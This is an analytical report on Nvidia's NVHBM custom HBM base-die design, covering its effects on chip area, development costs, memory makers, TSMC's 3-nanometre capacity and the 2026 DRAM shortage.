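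Nvidia says that matrix engines, vector units, SRAM, the on-chip network, and links to other chips compete for space on a chip. Matrix engines do most of the arithmetic in a language model, so more of them would speed up training and prefill if Nvidia could power and cool them. heise expects that Feynman could exceed 2,000 watts, and notes that chipmakers have yet to solve how to cool the lower dies in a stack of processors for mass production. Nvidia might therefore have room for more arithmetic units than it can run at full speed.

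SRAM needs less power than DRAM but takes up far more space per byte. Huang said at GTC that a Groq chip holds 500 MB of SRAM, compared with 288 GB of HBM for a Rubin GPU. A few dozen square millimetres of SRAM would hold much less than the Groq chip, which would be useful for intermediate results but too little for a model's weights or a long conversation's KV cache.

Links to other GPUs need more room with each generation. According to The Next Platform, NVLink bandwidth doubles to 3,600 GB/s per GPU with Rubin and doubles again with Rubin Ultra. But the space that NVHBM frees along the edge is not ideal for these links, because their wires would have to pass under the HBM stacks. Designers could instead put compute circuits or SRAM there and leave more of the other two edges for NVLink.

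Feynman should benefit more than Rubin would from moving circuits off the GPU. TrendForce's *NVIDIA GTC 2026 in Focus* (2026) cites reports that TSMC will make Feynman on A16, a 1.6-nanometre process. A PHY contains analogue circuits, which shrink much less than digital logic on newer processes. On A16 they would take up a larger share of a more expensive die, so it makes sense to replace them with a smaller link and move the controller to a cheaper die.

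How much of this space would go to compute depends on how Nvidia divides the GPU into dies. The same TrendForce article mentions speculation that Intel could make a separate input/output die for Feynman. If that die held the memory interfaces, NVHBM would make it smaller or leave room on it for other links, but wouldn't add any area to the compute dies.

### Why share the design with partners?

Developing a base die costs roughly the same whether Nvidia uses it in one product or ten. Engineers have to design and verify the controller and the link, pay for a set of masks (the templates that print the circuits), and test the result with each memory maker. Spread over all the stacks that use it, this gives

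cost per stack = development cost ÷ number of stacks + manufacturing cost

Suppose, for illustration, that development costs $400 million. A cloud company that needs 2 million stacks for its own XPU would pay $200 per stack for development, while Nvidia would pay $20 per stack if it needed 20 million for its GPUs. If they shared one design, the development cost would fall to about $18 per stack for both. Nvidia's 20 million is realistic, since the 2 million GPUs in its agreement with Amazon would need 16 million stacks if each had eight, as Rubin does.

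In this example, the partner saves $182 per stack and Nvidia saves only $2. Lower development costs are therefore a good reason for a partner to use NVHBM but a weak one for Nvidia to offer it. Nvidia could charge a licence fee of $100 per stack, and the partner would still pay much less than for its own design. The fee and the partner's entry into NVLink Fusion would probably be worth more to Nvidia than its own savings.

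If Nvidia and its partners use the same base die, testing also takes less work, because a memory maker can qualify the die once and then check how it works with each processor. A fault found in either a GPU or a partner's XPU can be fixed before it affects the other.

These savings are largest if GPUs and XPUs use the same base die, but Nvidia hasn't promised that they will. It may reuse only the controller and link designs on different base dies, for example to give its GPUs more bandwidth. Each base die would then need its own masks and qualification. A single die would be cheaper, but it would have to suit Nvidia's GPUs first, and a partner might have to pay for functions that its XPU doesn't need.

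## Who will make NVHBM, and what do memory makers gain or lose?

TSMC will probably make the NVHBM base die, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron will probably make the core dies and assemble the stacks. Nvidia has not named any of these companies, and the evidence for TSMC comes mainly from a South Korean newspaper report of October 2026. If the report is right, the memory makers will lose control of the base die but keep the DRAM and the stacking, which make up most of a stack's cost. While HBM is scarce, Nvidia will find it hard to get better terms by making them compete.

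### From Nvidia's design to a finished stack

Nvidia designs the base die, and a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs) manufactures it. *NVIDIA NVHBM Series 2* (Chen, 2026), a Taiwanese opinion column, describes the remaining steps for a stack from SK hynix. TSMC delivers wafers of base dies to SK hynix, which bonds 12 or 16 core dies onto each base die and tests the stack. SK hynix then sends the stack to TSMC, which packages it with the processor. The column cites no source for these steps, but they are plausible because TSMC already makes the base dies for SK hynix's HBM4.

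It is less clear who will pay for the base dies. Counterpoint Research wrote in August that the three memory makers would manufacture them to a single Nvidia design, which could mean that each maker orders its own from a foundry. Nvidia could also buy the dies itself and supply them to the makers. Suppose a stack costs $300 to produce, including $60 for the base die, and the maker charges 50% more than it spends. The maker earns $150 per stack if it buys the base die, but only $120 if Nvidia supplies it. The arrangement also determines who loses money when a stack fails and a good base die is scrapped with it.

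The semiconductor analyst Damnang describes three ways to design a custom base die. The memory maker can design it to a customer's specification, a chip design company such as Marvell can define it jointly with the memory makers, or the customer can design the logic itself, as Nvidia does. Nvidia's approach leaves the memory maker with the least design work.

Stacking is still difficult, and each maker has its own methods. According to Chen, SK hynix uses a process called MR-MUF, which melts the solder between the dies and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. An alternative called NCF places a film between the dies before pressing them together. TrendForce reports that MR-MUF conducts heat about twice as well as NCF, which matters for NVHBM because heat from the base die has to escape through the core dies. Another method, hybrid bonding, joins the dies directly without solder bumps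 and makes the stack thinner. The makers were considering it for sixteen-die HBM4 and have confirmed it for twenty-die HBM5.

Small differences in skill have large effects because one bad bond can ruin a stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, the share of working sixteen-die stacks is

0.99¹⁶ = 0.85

or 85%. At 98% per bond it is only 72%. The better maker therefore gets about 18% more working stacks from the same number of dies. A costlier base die makes this difference more valuable, since every failed stack wastes one.

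### The report that all three makers will use TSMC

The Seoul Economic Daily reported on 18 October 2026 that Nvidia had asked Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to use TSMC's process for the NVHBM base die, and that Samsung would use the 3-nanometre version. Reuters relayed the story, which Business Standard published as *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026). Samsung reportedly agreed after an internal review. It would be the first time Samsung has worked with TSMC, its main foundry rival, on manufacturing HBM.

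Nvidia also asked for core dies made with sixth-generation DRAM technology, known as 1c. "Sixth-generation" refers here to the DRAM manufacturing process, not the generation of HBM. Chang Po-yuan (2026), in *Samsung to Use TSMC's 3 nm Process for Next-Generation HBM Base Dies*, a Taiwanese account of the same story, adds that NVHBM builds on seventh-generation technology, the Korean press's usual term for HBM4E.

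According to the newspaper, the request is meant to make the stacks more consistent. Each memory maker produces base dies differently, so stacks built to the same design could still perform differently. A circuit's speed and power use depend on the transistors and wiring of the process that makes it, so Nvidia would have to verify its controller and link again for each process. With a single process, it could do most of that work once.

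Samsung will keep making its own base dies for standard HBM and for other customers' custom HBM. An unnamed source told the newspaper that Samsung is also assessing whether its foundry could make NVHBM base dies if demand exceeds TSMC's capacity. This would be a slow way to relieve a shortage, because foundries have different design rules and engineers would have to redo much of the physical layout, pay for new masks and qualify the result. Using a second foundry would also bring back the variation that Nvidia reportedly wants to avoid.

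TSMC's capacity could become a constraint because base dies take up a lot of silicon. If an NVHBM base die has the same footprint as SK hynix's HBM4 stack, 12.8 by 11 mm, a processor with eight stacks would need about 1,130 mm² of base dies. That is about 70% of the 1,600 mm² taken up by two 800 mm² compute dies, and the base dies and compute dies could compete for the same production lines. A problem at TSMC would affect all three memory makers at once, so having several suppliers would protect the supply of NVHBM less than it seems.

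As of early December 2026, neither Nvidia nor the companies involved appear to have confirmed or denied the report. Reuters attributed it to the newspaper and did not confirm it independently, but some of it matches earlier reporting. The Commercial Times wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's base die would use a 3-nanometre process. A month before the Seoul story, Hsiao (2026) wrote in the DIGITIMES article *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* that Samsung was reportedly pairing its own foundry with TSMC.

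TSMC did respond in November to a different rumour, that Nvidia had asked it to consider making 3D DRAM, a future type of memory. A spokesperson said TSMC remains focused on its foundry business and on logic chips (Lee Hyung-doo, 2026, *TSMC Officially Denies Entering the Memory Business*). A base die is a logic chip, so the statement is compatible with the Seoul report. It also suggests that TSMC won't compete with the memory makers for the core dies.

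### How this differs from the makers' own plans

Samsung would have to change foundries to meet the request, while SK hynix and Micron were already turning to TSMC. The table compares the makers' plans for their own HBM with the reported requirements for NVHBM.

| Maker | Base die for HBM4 | Base die for HBM4E | Core dies for HBM4E |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm | TSMC; 3 nm and 12 nm under consideration | 1c, according to press reports |
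| Samsung | Own foundry, 4 nm | Own foundry, 4 nm | 1c |
| Micron | In-house | TSMC; process not reported | Not reported |
| NVHBM, as reported | Does not apply | TSMC, 3 nm | 1c |

The SK hynix entries come from TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026), which relays South Korean press reports. An industry insider quoted there expected 3 nanometres to become the most common choice for HBM4E, though customers' requirements would vary. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Eyes 2nm Base Die for HBM5* (2026), a Samsung executive said at GTC in March that the company intends to move to its own 2-nanometre process for HBM5. Wang (2026), in *Samsung to use 2nm process for HBM5 base die as heat challenge grows*, attributes the move to the demands that faster memory places on logic performance, power efficiency and cooling.

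The requirement for 1c core dies looks much less disruptive, because Samsung already uses 1c for HBM4 and SK hynix reportedly plans to adopt it for HBM4E. This supports the earlier inference that NVHBM will use much the same DRAM as standard HBM4E, although dies made with the same process can still differ in design.

SK hynix is reportedly considering Intel as a source of base dies in addition to TSMC, according to Hsiao. Separately, Reuters reported at about the same time that SK hynix was discussing memory production in the United States with Intel, and could lease part of Intel's planned Ohio factory or form a joint venture with Intel and cloud companies. SK hynix said it had made no decision on either option, Kan (2026) reported in *SK hynix denies US production rumors linked to Intel* for The Korea Herald. That response concerns where SK hynix might make memory chips and doesn't settle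 whether Intel could make its base dies. If Nvidia requires TSMC for NVHBM, SK hynix could use Intel's base dies only in its other products.

### How much of a stack's value is in the base die?

Five days after Nvidia's announcement, Wccftech claimed in a headline that a base die costs three to four times as much as a core die. It also claimed that NVHBM would let Nvidia capture most of the value of HBM and reduce the three memory makers to commodity suppliers. NewMaxx (2026) reposted the headline in *With The HBM Base Die Costing 3-4x As Much As The Core Die*. The headline contains no evidence for the cost ratio.

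A separate estimate makes the ratio plausible. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025) reports that base dies from TSMC could account for up to 20% of the cost of SK hynix's HBM4. If a base die costs r times as much as a core die and the stack has n core dies, the base die's share of the silicon cost is

share = r ÷ (n + r)

With twelve core dies, a share of 20% means that r is 3. If the 20% is a share of the total cost, including stacking and testing, r would be somewhat higher. But 20% is TrendForce's upper figure, and a 10% share would make r about 1.3. The estimate is also for a 12-nanometre die, and the 3-nanometre die reported for NVHBM should cost more.

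The same formula shows that the conclusion in the headline doesn't follow from the ratio:

| Cost of base die relative to one core die | Share of silicon cost, 12 core dies | Share of silicon cost, 16 core dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 20% | 16% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 33% | 27% |

Even if the base die costs four times as much as a core die, it accounts for at most a quarter of the stack's silicon cost. In a stack with twelve core dies, it would have to cost more than twelve times as much as a core die to account for over half. TSMC would also receive the payment for making it. Nvidia would have to earn its income from a licence fee, a markup on the die, or the other products it sells through NVLink Fusion.

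Counterpoint considers the base die the place where accelerators now differ most, and argues that whoever controls it also controls the platform around it. Even a part that costs little to make can be very profitable if customers can't replace it. But memory makers can also profit from their core dies during a DRAM shortage, when they can charge far more for them than they cost to make.

### When can Nvidia switch suppliers?

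In ordinary custom HBM, a customer may develop a base die with one memory maker, and each then depends on the other. NVHBM makes this dependence less equal, because Nvidia could move an order from one qualified maker to another, while a maker with unsold NVHBM stacks could sell them only to companies that use Nvidia's interface. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's NVHBM Could Give It More Leverage With Memory Suppliers* (2026) reports a version of this argument from Damnang, who expects Nvidia to gain influence over the base die and system integration, and the memory makers to compete more directly on their DRAM. A maker that improves its yield might also find it harder to keep the savings, since Nvidia could use rival offers to demand a lower price.

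Damnang attaches two conditions to this. More than one maker must qualify, and another maker must have enough spare capacity to take on the order. The second condition is harder to meet than it may seem. Nvidia can do without a supplier only if

combined capacity of the other suppliers ≥ Nvidia's demand

Suppose Nvidia needs 100 units and its three suppliers can make 50, 35 and 25. Their total capacity is 110, which is 10 more than Nvidia needs. Without the smallest supplier, the other two could make only 85 units, and without the largest, only 60, so Nvidia can't drop any of them. A common design lets Nvidia shift up to 10 units of orders to whichever supplier offers the best terms, but it doesn't add any spare capacity.

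Spare HBM capacity was scarce in late 2026. Samsung told investors in October that it had already sold its HBM output for 2027. The memory makers can also use their core dies in other products. Samsung plans to use the same core dies in standard and custom stacks, so if Nvidia offers too little for NVHBM, Samsung can combine them with its own base dies and sell the stacks to another customer.

Nvidia's handling of HBM4 suggests that it will compromise when supply is tight. Before HBM4 entered mass production, Nvidia wanted faster parts than the standard required, but TrendForce thought Nvidia cared most about getting enough of them. If the higher specification limited supply or raised cost or power too much, TrendForce expected Nvidia either to abandon it or to accept different grades from different makers. If Nvidia accepted different grades of NVHBM, the stacks would no longer be fully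 interchangeable, and it would lose some of the advantage of a common design.

The makers' different via layouts are also a technical obstacle, because the base die has to match them. Nvidia has to either get all three makers to adopt a common layout or produce a different version of the base die for each. A common layout would require some makers to redesign their DRAM. With separate versions, a base die made for SK hynix would not fit Samsung's core dies, so Nvidia could not quickly redirect finished base dies from one to the other. Nvidia's phrase "standard NVHBM implementation" could describe either approach, since the interface to the processor would be the same in both.

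Hsiao describes growing competition among foundries to make HBM base dies, but questions whether buying from a second foundry would necessarily save money. Each additional source has its own design and testing costs, which pay off only if the orders are large enough.

NVHBM should improve Nvidia's bargaining position more in a market with surplus HBM than in the market of 2026. The balance of supply and demand could be different by the time NVHBM ships in volume, perhaps in 2028.

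### Losing a say in the design

The memory makers help write the JEDEC standard, but they don't have the same rights over Nvidia's design. At a standards forum on 1 December 2026, Yoon Tae-sik, a team leader at SK hynix, explained why influence over a standard matters, according to Kwon's report for iNews24. He gave the example of HBM3, which has about 7,000 metal contacts on its underside. Memory makers and their customers negotiate the position and purpose of each contact within JEDEC. Yoon warned that SK hynix might have to redo its entire design if a standard didn't suit its architecture.

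SK hynix therefore studies why its rivals propose changes and then supports them, opposes them or suggests a compromise. Yoon said that a proposal also carries more weight if it contains what customers want. Nvidia says that it designs the NVHBM base die with the memory makers, but it has published nothing that gives them a vote. If the design suited one maker's DRAM better than another's, the other maker would have to adapt its DRAM or give up the NVHBM business.

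Kim Joungho, a professor at South Korea's KAIST who specialises in HBM, made the criticism more sharply the next day. According to Kwon, Kim accused Nvidia of trying to bind the industry to its own technology, first with NVLink and now with memory, and called this part of an "invisible war". Kwon also notes that customers would find it easier to qualify several suppliers.

Kim was earlier more hopeful about custom HBM. According to Fireside Alpha, an investment newsletter, he argued that it will end the usual cycles of the memory business. Makers of ordinary DRAM tend to expand when prices are high and then lose money when demand falls, because they all sell similar chips. A custom product can avoid this if the customer orders it in advance. The two views are compatible because the benefit depends on the contract. If Nvidia commits to buying a certain volume from each maker, NVHBM could steady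 their income. If Nvidia remains free to move orders between them, the makers will still bear the risk of a downturn, and with a product that few others can buy.

### Nvidia's agreement with SK hynix

On 7 June 2026, before it unveiled NVHBM, Nvidia (2026) announced a multiyear partnership with the memory maker SK hynix to develop memory in line with Nvidia's roadmap and expand supply. In the announcement, Nvidia cites the long development cycles, advanced manufacturing and capital investment that new memory requires. SK hynix (2026) says the two companies will also apply AI to chip design and manufacturing, using Nvidia's software to speed up SK hynix's simulations and run digital models of its factories.

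Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*, interprets the deal as an exchange in which Nvidia secures its supply and SK hynix gets predictable sales. That fits the market at the time, because a buyer that could easily switch suppliers would have less reason to commit, and a manufacturer needs some assurance of demand before spending billions on a factory.

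On 24 July, Nvidia (2026) announced letters of intent with SK Group, SK hynix's parent, for an expanded partnership worth more than $500 billion. This total covers AI data centres as well as memory, so it doesn't show how much HBM Nvidia will buy. The memory part is a long-term arrangement to secure and jointly develop new products, including HBM. A letter of intent usually leaves the binding terms to a later contract.

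Both announcements came before Nvidia presented NVHBM in August, and neither establishes that SK hynix will make it. SK hynix is still the most likely first supplier, because it develops memory with Nvidia and has experience stacking DRAM on TSMC's base dies. But the partnership isn't exclusive, and all three makers had qualified to supply HBM4 for Vera Rubin by June, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix to Supply Memory for NVIDIA Vera CPU as Partnership Deepens* (2026).

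### Which makers have the most to lose?

Samsung would have to give up the most. It can make the DRAM, the base die and the finished package itself, and it has promoted this as an advantage over its rivals. Its 4-nanometre base die was also more advanced than the 12-nanometre die in SK hynix's HBM4. If every NVHBM stack has the same TSMC base die, Samsung can't use either advantage to win NVHBM orders. Chen exaggerates in calling this a devastating blow to Samsung's strategy, because Samsung keeps its own process for every other HBM product and its foundry still makes the Groq 3 inference chip for Nvidia. By accepting TSMC's process, Samsung can also sell its DRAM for a product that its rivals might otherwise supply alone.

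SK hynix wouldn't have to change its manufacturing much, but it could lose some of its lead. Its experience with TSMC would be less of an advantage if Samsung and Micron used the same process and the same Nvidia design. It would then have to compete more on DRAM, stacking and the volume it can deliver. The company told investors in the autumn that custom HBM was growing in importance, so it evidently sees an opportunity. But that remark covers products for all its customers, and many of those products could give SK hynix more design work than NVHBM would.

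Micron could benefit most from a design someone else has paid for. It delayed its move to foundry-made base dies until HBM4E because of the cost, according to the South Korean newspaper Digital Daily, which TrendForce cites. With NVHBM, it could offer an advanced base die without developing the controller and link itself. But timing may be a problem because Micron's customised HBM4E will come after its standard version. If SK hynix and Samsung qualify their NVHBM stacks first, Nvidia would start with two suppliers instead of three.

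## Would NVHBM ease the memory shortage?

NVHBM probably won't do much to ease the memory shortage, because it doesn't add to the supply of DRAM and may arrive after the worst of the shortage is over. It could let some chips work with fewer stacks, but those chips would hold less data, and AI companies would probably buy whatever memory this saved. It would also increase demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre production, which is scarce too.

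### Prices and forecasts in late 2026

The shortage affects every kind of DRAM. A basic chip used in laptops cost $27.50 in October, more than double its price a year earlier and its nineteenth monthly record in a row, according to Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives Counterpoint's estimate for the whole market: revenue in the third quarter was up 369% on a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments were up only about 4%. The average price was therefore about

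4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5

times as high as a year before. Some of that increase may come from a shift towards expensive products such as HBM.

Prices are now rising more slowly. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter, and Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported a sharp slowdown in the fourth. But slower price rises don't mean that memory is easier to get. TrendForce wrote that PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, and added in *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) that several US cloud companies have multi-year contracts that limit price rises.

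Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. They probably meant supply to buyers without long-term contracts, since all three makers are expanding production.

HBM prices follow a different schedule because makers sell HBM on annual contracts. As other DRAM prices rose sharply in 2026, HBM became less profitable than some server memory, according to TrendForce research in Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. The makers could then demand much higher prices for 2027. TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to be "multiples higher" that year, according to a headline that NewMaxx (2026) reposted in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*. Deep News reports a sevenfold rise in HBM spot prices, but that figure may describe other DRAM, since HBM sells mainly on contract.

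Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years. TrendForce expects memory prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026). *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that memory makers expect the shortage to last into 2028, and that SK hynix expects it to last until 2030. The AI model Claude wrote that report, so these dates are less reliable than the makers' own statements would be. The report also says AI data centres have already committed to buying most of the HBM that makers will produce in 2027, which fits Samsung's statement that its own output for that year is sold out.

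The chief executive of Team Group, which sells memory modules, expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and sees no sign of falling prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*. Sellers have a reason to predict a long shortage, because worried customers sign longer contracts, but they also know their own production plans better than outside analysts do.

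The memory analyst Jim Handy, cited by Deep News, says DRAM makers built hardly any new factories for more than a decade because improved processes gave them enough growth. He estimates that new capacity takes about two years even on an aggressive schedule, so a factory begun in August 2026 would start production around August 2028. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July that new factories were already coming online at all three makers, but it still forecast a wider gap between supply and demand in 2027.

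### Why HBM makes the shortage worse

HBM uses far more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. Handy estimates that a wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. The vias and the wide interface take up space on each die, and a fault in one layer can ruin a whole stack.

Suppose 100 wafers would produce 300 units of ordinary DRAM. If the makers switch ten of those wafers to HBM, they produce 270 units of ordinary DRAM and 10 of HBM. The supply of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%, and total output falls by about 7%.

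Each AI accelerator also needs a lot of memory silicon. According to Deep News, Micron's speaker at Hot Chips estimated that a GPU package with four twelve-layer HBM stacks contains about eight times as much memory silicon as GPU silicon.

However, the shortage also comes from CPU demand for ordinary DRAM, which NVHBM can't reduce. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes how AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need more CPU processing. Servers are moving from one CPU for every four GPUs towards one for each GPU.

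### Could a chip use fewer stacks?

The base die doesn't store the model's data, so a better one doesn't add memory. NVHBM can save DRAM only if its extra bandwidth lets a chip use fewer stacks. The number a chip needs is the larger of these two results, rounded up:

bandwidth needed ÷ bandwidth per stack

capacity needed ÷ capacity per stack

An XPU with ten standard 48 GB HBM4E stacks, each delivering 3.6 TB/s, has 36 TB/s of bandwidth and 480 GB of capacity. If NVHBM delivers the full 30% gain that Nvidia claims, each stack would provide 4.68 TB/s. Eight stacks would then provide 37.4 TB/s, slightly more than the original ten, and use 96 core dies instead of 120. But if NVHBM stacks also hold 48 GB, the XPU's capacity would fall by 20%, to 384 GB. An XPU that needs 450 GB would still need ten stacks.

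Taller stacks would restore the capacity but cancel the DRAM saving. Eight stacks of sixteen core dies each would hold 512 GB but use 128 core dies, more than the original ten stacks. NVHBM saves DRAM only to the extent that the chip's designer accepts less capacity.

How much that matters depends on the model. The next table uses the earlier example of a 10 GB KV cache per user and assumes that the rest of the memory holds as many of these caches as will fit. The speeds are upper limits that count only memory traffic.

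| Model weights on the chip | Ten standard stacks | Eight NVHBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 GB | 44 users, 3,300 tokens per second in total | 34 users, 3,350 tokens per second in total |
| 300 GB | 18 users, 1,350 tokens per second in total | 8 users, 790 tokens per second in total |

With the small model, the chip serves ten fewer users but produces as much text as before, because each step reads less data and finishes sooner. With the large model, the weights take up most of the memory on either chip, so losing 96 GB removes more than half of the memory left for users. An operator could avoid this by spreading the model over eight connected chips, which would leave 37.5 GB of weights on each, but the chips would then have to exchange data at every step.

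Some operators could therefore accept eight stacks without losing much output. Eight stacks would suit operators less if they keep the caches of idle conversations in HBM, ready for the user's next message, because those caches need capacity but hardly any bandwidth.

### Shorter stacks save more, and sooner

Nvidia is reportedly already giving up memory capacity per stack to make its supply go further. The day after Nvidia announced NVHBM, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* that the company had asked Samsung and SK hynix to make stacks with eight core dies a larger share of the HBM4 for its Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia reportedly wanted more flexibility in balancing heat, packaging yield and memory supply.

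An eight-die stack uses a third less DRAM than a twelve-die one, so the same number of core dies makes 50% more stacks. The capacity of a Rubin GPU with eight stacks would fall from 288 GB to 192 GB. Peak bandwidth could stay the same, because a shorter stack's interface is just as wide.

This saves more DRAM than the 20% in the NVHBM example, and it works with standard HBM4 and existing GPUs. A designer could combine the two methods, but shorter stacks need 50% more base dies per gigabyte. That would be a disadvantage for NVHBM, whose base die is likely to be expensive.

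### Would faster qualification help?

With a common design, an XPU designer would have less to check when it adds a second or third supplier, so a maker whose stacks are waiting for approval could start selling them sooner.

But faster qualification mostly changes who gets the DRAM rather than how much is made, because a maker waiting for one customer's approval can use its wafers for ordinary memory or another customer's HBM. NVHBM also adds testing work at first, since each maker would have to qualify a new base die and link.

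Yield could matter more. If Nvidia's base die has repair circuits like those in Samsung's custom design, makers could save some stacks they would otherwise throw away. But a more complicated base die can also fail in more ways.

### Base dies would compete for 3-nanometre wafers

If the reports that all three makers will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process are right, NVHBM will depend on production lines that are already full. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put their output at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, still too little to meet demand. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that capacity remained short in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest share. Amazon's Annapurna Labs, the first NVHBM partner, had secured more 3-nanometre capacity for its AI chips.

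TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on 4 December that the company had no more wafer capacity to allocate and that late equipment deliveries were limiting its expansion (Eastmoney's *TSMC's C.C. Wei: No Extra Wafer Capacity to Allocate* (2026)). ETTV America's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Phoenix P5* (2026) describes the equipment remark as a joke at the suppliers' expense. Even so, the remark is a change from July, when TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks to expansion (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)).

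Base dies wouldn't need a large share of TSMC's output. If each has the same footprint as SK hynix's HBM4 stack, about 440 fit on a wafer. If 400 of those work, two million stacks a year for one cloud company's XPU would take 5,000 wafers, or about 0.25% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output. Another 20 million stacks a year for Nvidia's GPUs would take 50,000 wafers, or about 2.5%. TSMC could manage that, but while its lines are full, it would have to take those wafers from another product.

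Moving the controller and shrinking the PHY frees some space on the compute die, but far less than the base die takes up. In Yogananda and Li's model, each stack saves at most 17 mm² on the compute die. The base die covers about 141 mm², so if the compute die is also made on the 3-nanometre process, each stack would add roughly eight times as much 3-nanometre silicon as it saves.

This comparison assumes that a standard stack would use a base die made on a different process. SK hynix is considering 3 nanometres for its own HBM4E, so some of the demand for 3-nanometre capacity may exist without NVHBM. Wei already includes HBM base dies among the products that need that capacity, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.

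TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to 3 nanometres and adding factories:

| New 3-nanometre capacity | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

The first and last dates come from TrendForce. TSMC decided in October to build the further Tainan factory, as Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. At the same time, it brought forward the start in Arizona, according to Zhang's Chinese report *TSMC Earnings Call*. If TSMC keeps to this schedule, it will have much more capacity by the time NVHBM needs it in volume. The obvious risk to the schedule is late equipment.

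### Who would get the memory that NVHBM saves?

Suppose memory makers can supply 10 million stacks of HBM for a type of XPU that uses ten stacks. That is enough for 1 million XPUs. If NVHBM reduced the number to eight stacks per XPU, the same supply would be enough for 1.25 million. AI companies would probably buy the extra XPUs, so the memory makers would use as many wafers for HBM as before. NVHBM would then ease the shortage for AI companies, provided they could also get enough compute dies and packaging, but it would not help laptop makers.

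Handy expects this kind of response. He says that when a new technique cuts memory needs to a sixth, large cloud companies typically process six times as many tokens on the same budget. This is an analyst's judgement, and it would be less accurate if demand for AI services stopped growing, but it seems reasonable while customers are signing contracts years ahead.

NVHBM could even leave less memory for other buyers. If it makes each stack more useful, AI companies can afford to pay more per stack. Memory makers would then have more reason to switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which yields only a third as many gigabytes per wafer.

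Custom stacks are also harder to reassign when plans change. If a cloud company delays an XPU that uses standard HBM4E, the memory maker can offer the stacks to another customer that has qualified them, but NVHBM stacks fit only chips with Nvidia's interface. A surplus of 100,000 NVHBM stacks of 48 GB each could leave 4.8 million GB of memory unused. By Handy's ratio, the same wafers could have produced 14.4 million GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 900,000 laptops with 16 GB each.

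This risk would be much smaller if Nvidia's own GPUs used the same stacks, since Nvidia could probably take the surplus. A maker can also limit its losses by not bonding the core dies to Nvidia's base dies until the customer is ready for the stacks.

### Will NVHBM arrive in time?

Nvidia hasn't given a shipping date for NVHBM, but the first chips with it will probably appear around the second half of 2028, when Feynman is due. If TrendForce is right, prices will have been stable for some time and started to fall by then, so NVHBM would miss the shortage almost completely.

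If SK hynix is right and the shortage lasts until 2030, NVHBM could have about two years to make a difference. However, it would start with small volumes, and most accelerators in use would still have standard HBM. If a fifth of new HBM stacks were NVHBM and each chip that used them needed 20% fewer stacks, total demand for HBM would fall by about 5%, or less if AI companies used the saving for more chips.

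Meanwhile, Nvidia is securing the other parts it needs. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced wider commitments with TSMC, the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL, the manufacturer Foxconn, and the substrate makers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Substrates are the boards on which chip packages are built. Kinsus plans to raise its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is a separate company from the Samsung business that makes memory.

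None of the partners in the announcement makes DRAM. Nvidia has a separate agreement with SK hynix for memory, but the new commitments are likely to increase demand for HBM because the additional packages need memory. Kinsus expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the additional capacity in place by the third quarter of 2028, around the time Feynman is due.

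## What choices does NVHBM give companies that design their own AI chips?

A company that designs its own AI chip can connect it to standard HBM4E, commission its own custom base die, or join NVLink Fusion and use NVHBM. NVHBM should take much less engineering than commissioning a custom die, and Nvidia promises that several memory makers will sell it. But the chip then depends on an interface that belongs to Nvidia, whose GPUs compete with it. That dependence lasts at least as long as the chip design, though a large cloud company can limit it by using NVHBM in only some of its chips.

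### Marvell's version came first

On 10 December 2024, more than twenty months before Nvidia announced NVHBM, Marvell (2024) announced a custom HBM design for the XPUs it develops with cloud companies. It offered the design to all its custom-chip customers and worked with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix to define the products. Counterpoint Research considers Marvell's design the same architecture as NVHBM and notes that Marvell specified it in more detail than Nvidia did.

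The main claims come from Marvell's product page *Custom HBM Compute Architecture*. The link speed comes from a company slide described in Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions* (2024).

| Subject | Marvell's claim | Nvidia's claim for NVHBM |
|---|---|---|
| Compute area | Up to 25% more | Up to 25% more |
| Memory capacity | 33% more | None |
| Power | 70% less for the memory interface | 15% less for the HBM |
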